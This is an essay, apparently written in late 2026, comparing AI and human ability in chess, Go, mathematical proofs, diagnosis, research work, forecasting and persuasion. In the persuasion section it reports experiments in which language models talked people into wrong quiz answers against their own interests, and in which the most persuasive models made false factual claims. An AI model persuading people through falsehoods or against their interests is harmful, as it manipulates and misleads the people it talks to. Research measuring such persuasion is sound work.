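The limits on neurons could plausibly put a ceiling near the human level, but they don't apply to machines. The only other possible cause is diminishing returns as steep as those in Chalmers's example, and there is no good evidence that returns diminish that steeply. Physics allows far more computing than a brain performs. No theory yet predicts how much better a mind could be with that much computing, so we have to find out by building larger and better machines and testing them.

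## Where have machines gone beyond the best people, and where have they not?

If a machine beats the best people at something, people are not at the ceiling for that ability. A machine's loss is much weaker evidence that they are, since a better design might win next year. By the end of 2026, machines had far outplayed people at chess, solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics and beaten doctors at diagnosing simulated cases. They still made mistakes on questions most people find easy.

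### Chess and Go

The highest chess rating any person has had is 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. Stockfish, the leading free chess program, is rated above 3,600 on the lists that compare chess engines. The gap of 750 points is approximate because people and engines rarely play rated games against each other. On the Elo scale, it means odds of about 75 to 1, so Carlsen could expect about two or three draws and no wins in 100 games. The engine Leela Chess Zero has beaten grandmasters in fast games after starting without one of its knights. In a game between two grandmasters, the one missing a knight would almost always lose.

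Speed explains only part of this lead. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network that played fast games at grandmaster level without looking ahead, by judging how good each possible move was. Its judgement alone was therefore about as good as a grandmaster's judgement and calculation combined.

Engines also seem to be close to perfect play. Computers have worked out the best moves for every position with seven or fewer pieces. The evidence for the full game is indirect. The best engines nearly always draw when they play each other from the normal starting position, so the organisers of their main tournament make them start from openings that favour one side. If a perfect player beat today's best engine once in 50 games and drew the rest, it would score 51 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 rating points. The best human player would then be about 750 points below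 perfect play. But engines might draw so often partly because they share weaknesses that a perfect player might exploit.

In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any professional. This showed that KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a large ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this weakness and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program. A machine can therefore be much better than people on average and still make mistakes that a club player would avoid.

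### Mathematics

Mathematicians have no rating list, but in 2026 AI systems solved several famous problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve.

| Problem | Date posed | AI proof | What people had achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 1946 | May 2026 | A weaker arrangement of points |
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | October 2026 | A proof of a weaker conjecture |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Weaker form of the 1859 hypothesis | October 2026 | Some of the techniques in the proof |
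| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | An unfinished draft of about 900 pages |

The unit-distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model found a better one, as The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* describes. Compared with the grid, it gains about 1 per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, which adds up to 22 per cent over twenty doublings. The model used decades-old tools from algebraic number theory that had seemed to have little to do with the problem.

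The mathematician Thomas Bloom listed four conditions that a person would have had to meet to find this arrangement. They had to spend a long time on the problem, try to prove Erdős wrong, want to carry his construction over to other number systems, and know a specialised part of number theory. If one in ten of the people able to work on the problem met each condition, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would meet all four, and there may not be 10,000 people able to work on it. The model met all four, which Bloom attributes to its patience and wide knowledge of techniques. People then substantially improved on the result within weeks, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

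The zeros of the zeta function control how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter for this have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8. Number theorists had not been able to do this for any number below 1, and many had expected such a proof to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

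The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks more original. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that fixing one determines the other. If P ≠ NP, it implies that no efficient method can always satisfy even 1 per cent of the rules in puzzles where some solution satisfies 99 per cent. OpenAI's proof uses a new code, a redundant way of writing down an answer that lets someone catch errors by reading only a few symbols. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, who had worked towards a proof for years. She called the code "completely new" and bizarre, and said the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI.

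On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. Alpöge's note about it, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the argument as a descendant of one that Stepanov used in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Suppose a polynomial of degree D, not zero everywhere, has a zero that repeats M times at each of N points. It can have at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

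N × M ≤ D.

Building such a polynomial with a large M and a modest D therefore proves that there are few points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude imitated one with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length X, it suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a thousand lifts for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. He had steered the work towards the right analogy, but says Claude far outpaced him near the end.

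It is unclear whether the proof contains a new kind of idea. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that it seems to use "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann proof. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the proof is a deep conceptual advance and how much relies on existing techniques.

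*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the widest look at this question so far. Xie had Claude read the papers on 38 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release and compare their methods with earlier work. Claude graded the code in the Unique Games proof as new, and most of the other methods as new combinations of known ones. A typical example applies a 1983 theorem about certain maps to a question about infinite groups. Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks people have built. These grades are provisional, because an AI made them and might have missed earlier work, but they agree with experts' assessments of individual proofs.

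The number of copies and their speed also mattered. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) describes many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model working together on a question about quantum computers. Some searched for existing ideas, while others proposed new ones, tested combinations or supervised the rest. In the summer, OpenAI's model solved a problem about quantum games that the complexity theorist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. He describes his mixed feelings about it in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026).

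### How far ahead are the machines in mathematics?

On some of these problems, people were not far behind. Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had worked for seven years on questions close to the Unique Games Conjecture. When he heard on 11 September that OpenAI might have a proof of that conjecture, he and two students took three days to post a 95-page proof of a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. They had finished the mathematics months earlier, according to Huxiu's *MIT团队赶在OpenAI公布前发布唯一博弈猜想相关95页证明* (2026), a Chinese news article. Alessandro Maria Masullo had also written a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, though he said it still had many issues. If the draft turns out to be right, one person nearly matched the machine on the hardest of these problems.

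No machine has yet produced an explanation that people can't follow, which would be evidence that human understanding isn't universal. The Riemann proof looked like one for a few days. It was 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped verify it, told Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, his colleagues and Claude had cut it to 76,000 lines, removing more than 99 per cent of its length as unnecessary.

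Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the main argument in 15 steps. A central idea is to build objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. A nonzero whole number divisible by 2^20 is at least about a million, so a limit on its size also limits how divisible it can be, much as a polynomial's degree limits its repeated zeros.

Something similar happened with the Komlós conjecture. It says that, given any number of arrows no longer than 1, in any number of dimensions, you can reverse some of them so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed bound. The first proof, by an AI research agent, used advanced mathematics. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) explains that much of it was needed only to get the best possible bound, and presents an elementary proof. So the difficulty of a machine's first proof is a poor guide to how far its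 thinking is beyond ours.

Even so, the machines solved in months what the best people had failed to solve in decades, which is strong evidence that human mathematicians are far from the highest achievable speed and breadth of knowledge. The evidence about quality is weaker. A few constructions, such as the Unique Games code, seem foreign even to experts. Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that commentators at first took for a mistake. Go players later learned from AlphaGo's style, and mathematicians may learn from these proofs too.

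### Diagnosis

*Building Medical Superintelligence* describes a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. An AI system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. On the hardest cases, which came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physicians could consult reference materials.

| Cases | AI system correct | Physicians correct |
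|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the journal | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Unlike in most fields, the highest possible score here is known, because every published case has a known answer, and the physicians scored far below 100 per cent. But the journal's cases range over all of medicine, and a hospital would normally call in a specialist for a rare disease. The study therefore shows that the system beats a single generalist, not that it beats the best team of doctors. It is harder to attribute the 33-point gap on the more typical cases to a lack of specialists. Testing with simulated patients also leaves out much of what a doctor does, such as noticing that someone is hiding a symptom or judging how ill they look.

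### Ordinary work and easy questions

Machines do worse on work without a clear right answer. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

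In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious weakness, because a researcher who can't tell good work from bad can't improve by trying again. The results come from one small organisation whose staff know its standards well, but they give some reason to doubt that a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis could do every intellectual job.

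*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. Google researchers built them from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When the researchers counted an answer only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of the question, the average fell to 86 per cent. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the mistakes.

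Even at a score of 97 per cent, errors add up in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time and can't detect its mistakes will finish 20 steps without an error only 54 per cent of the time, and 50 steps only 22 per cent. The choice of questions makes the models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy ones. Still, no machine at the end of 2026 was better than people at everything.

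### Are people near the limit in forecasting and persuasion?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare many important tasks to calling a coin toss. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting, especially teams using simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think people are hard to sway however intelligent the persuader is.

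Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, while a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026.

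If machines matched superforecasters, that would be consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, which allows machines to match trained people. A clear and lasting lead would count against it. We can't tell from the scores how much further forecasting could improve, because nobody knows what the best possible forecaster would score on the same questions.

Forecasts about the Riemann proof are a small example of predictions that could have been much better. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, before the end of the year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date for a proof was about 2035. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a probability of 0.05 per cent,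 according to Mowshowitz. Alpöge and Claude had finished the argument by 16 November, so by then only people who hadn't heard about it were still uncertain. Claude mainly missed the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed. A single surprise is weak evidence about anyone's skill, since an event with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten. But this one suggests that forecasts often fail for lack of information or reasoning, not just because of chance.

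The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which people earned money for correct quiz answers while a chat partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The model succeeded more often, even when it argued for a wrong answer against the quiz taker's own interests, though only small sums were at stake. However, the human persuaders were not professionals, and changing someone's quiz answer is much easier than persuading them to give up their savings.

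A larger experiment suggests that the machines' advantage comes from the number of factual claims they can make. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, some of them false. Training a model to persuade made more difference than making it larger. A machine can produce relevant facts on any subject within seconds, which gives it an advantage over a trained campaigner even if it understands people no better. Nobody has shown how far this advantage goes, so people may be closer to the limit in persuasion than in chess, but they don't seem to have reached it.

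### Does human training data set a ceiling?

Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and some infer from this that the models can never become more intelligent than people. They argue that a student who only copies a teacher will at best become as good as the teacher.

Predicting a text can be harder than writing it, though. Someone can write down the product of two large numbers after using a calculator, but a system that predicts the digits without one has to work them out. A model also learns from millions of writers, none of whom knows everything the others know. Bloom's account of the unit-distance proof shows how much a mind can achieve by combining what is already in the literature.

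The stronger reply is that machines need not learn only from text. AlphaGo Zero could learn from its own games because the rules of Go settle who has won. Mathematics has an equally clear test, because the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned by attempting a vast number of problems and reinforcing the choices that led to proofs Lean accepted. It was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

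A reliable test lets a model learn from its rare successes. Suppose a model trained on human writing solves a hard problem in only one of every 1,000 tries. In 5,000 independent tries, it has a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. With a test, the model's trainers can pick out the correct answer, which would otherwise be lost among thousands of wrong ones, and use it as a new training example. The model might then succeed once in 100 tries and be ready for harder problems. Repeating this process can take the model beyond anything in the writing it was first trained on.

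The remaining limit depends on how well the work can be tested. If people grade it, training can't reliably reward anything better than the graders can recognise. This may be why the models in Epoch's tests did so much worse than their mathematical ability would suggest, since no program can check whether a research report has emphasised the right point. Understanding AI similarly suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and adds that this probably includes making AI better at building AI.

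Forecasting and persuasion can both be tested without human graders. A forecast can be checked against what happens, and a persuader can see at once whether someone has changed their answer. Forecasts take longer to check than proofs because trainers have to wait for the events, unless they use past events and keep the model from seeing how those turned out. This delay slows improvement, which may explain why machines took longer to catch up with people in forecasting than in chess.
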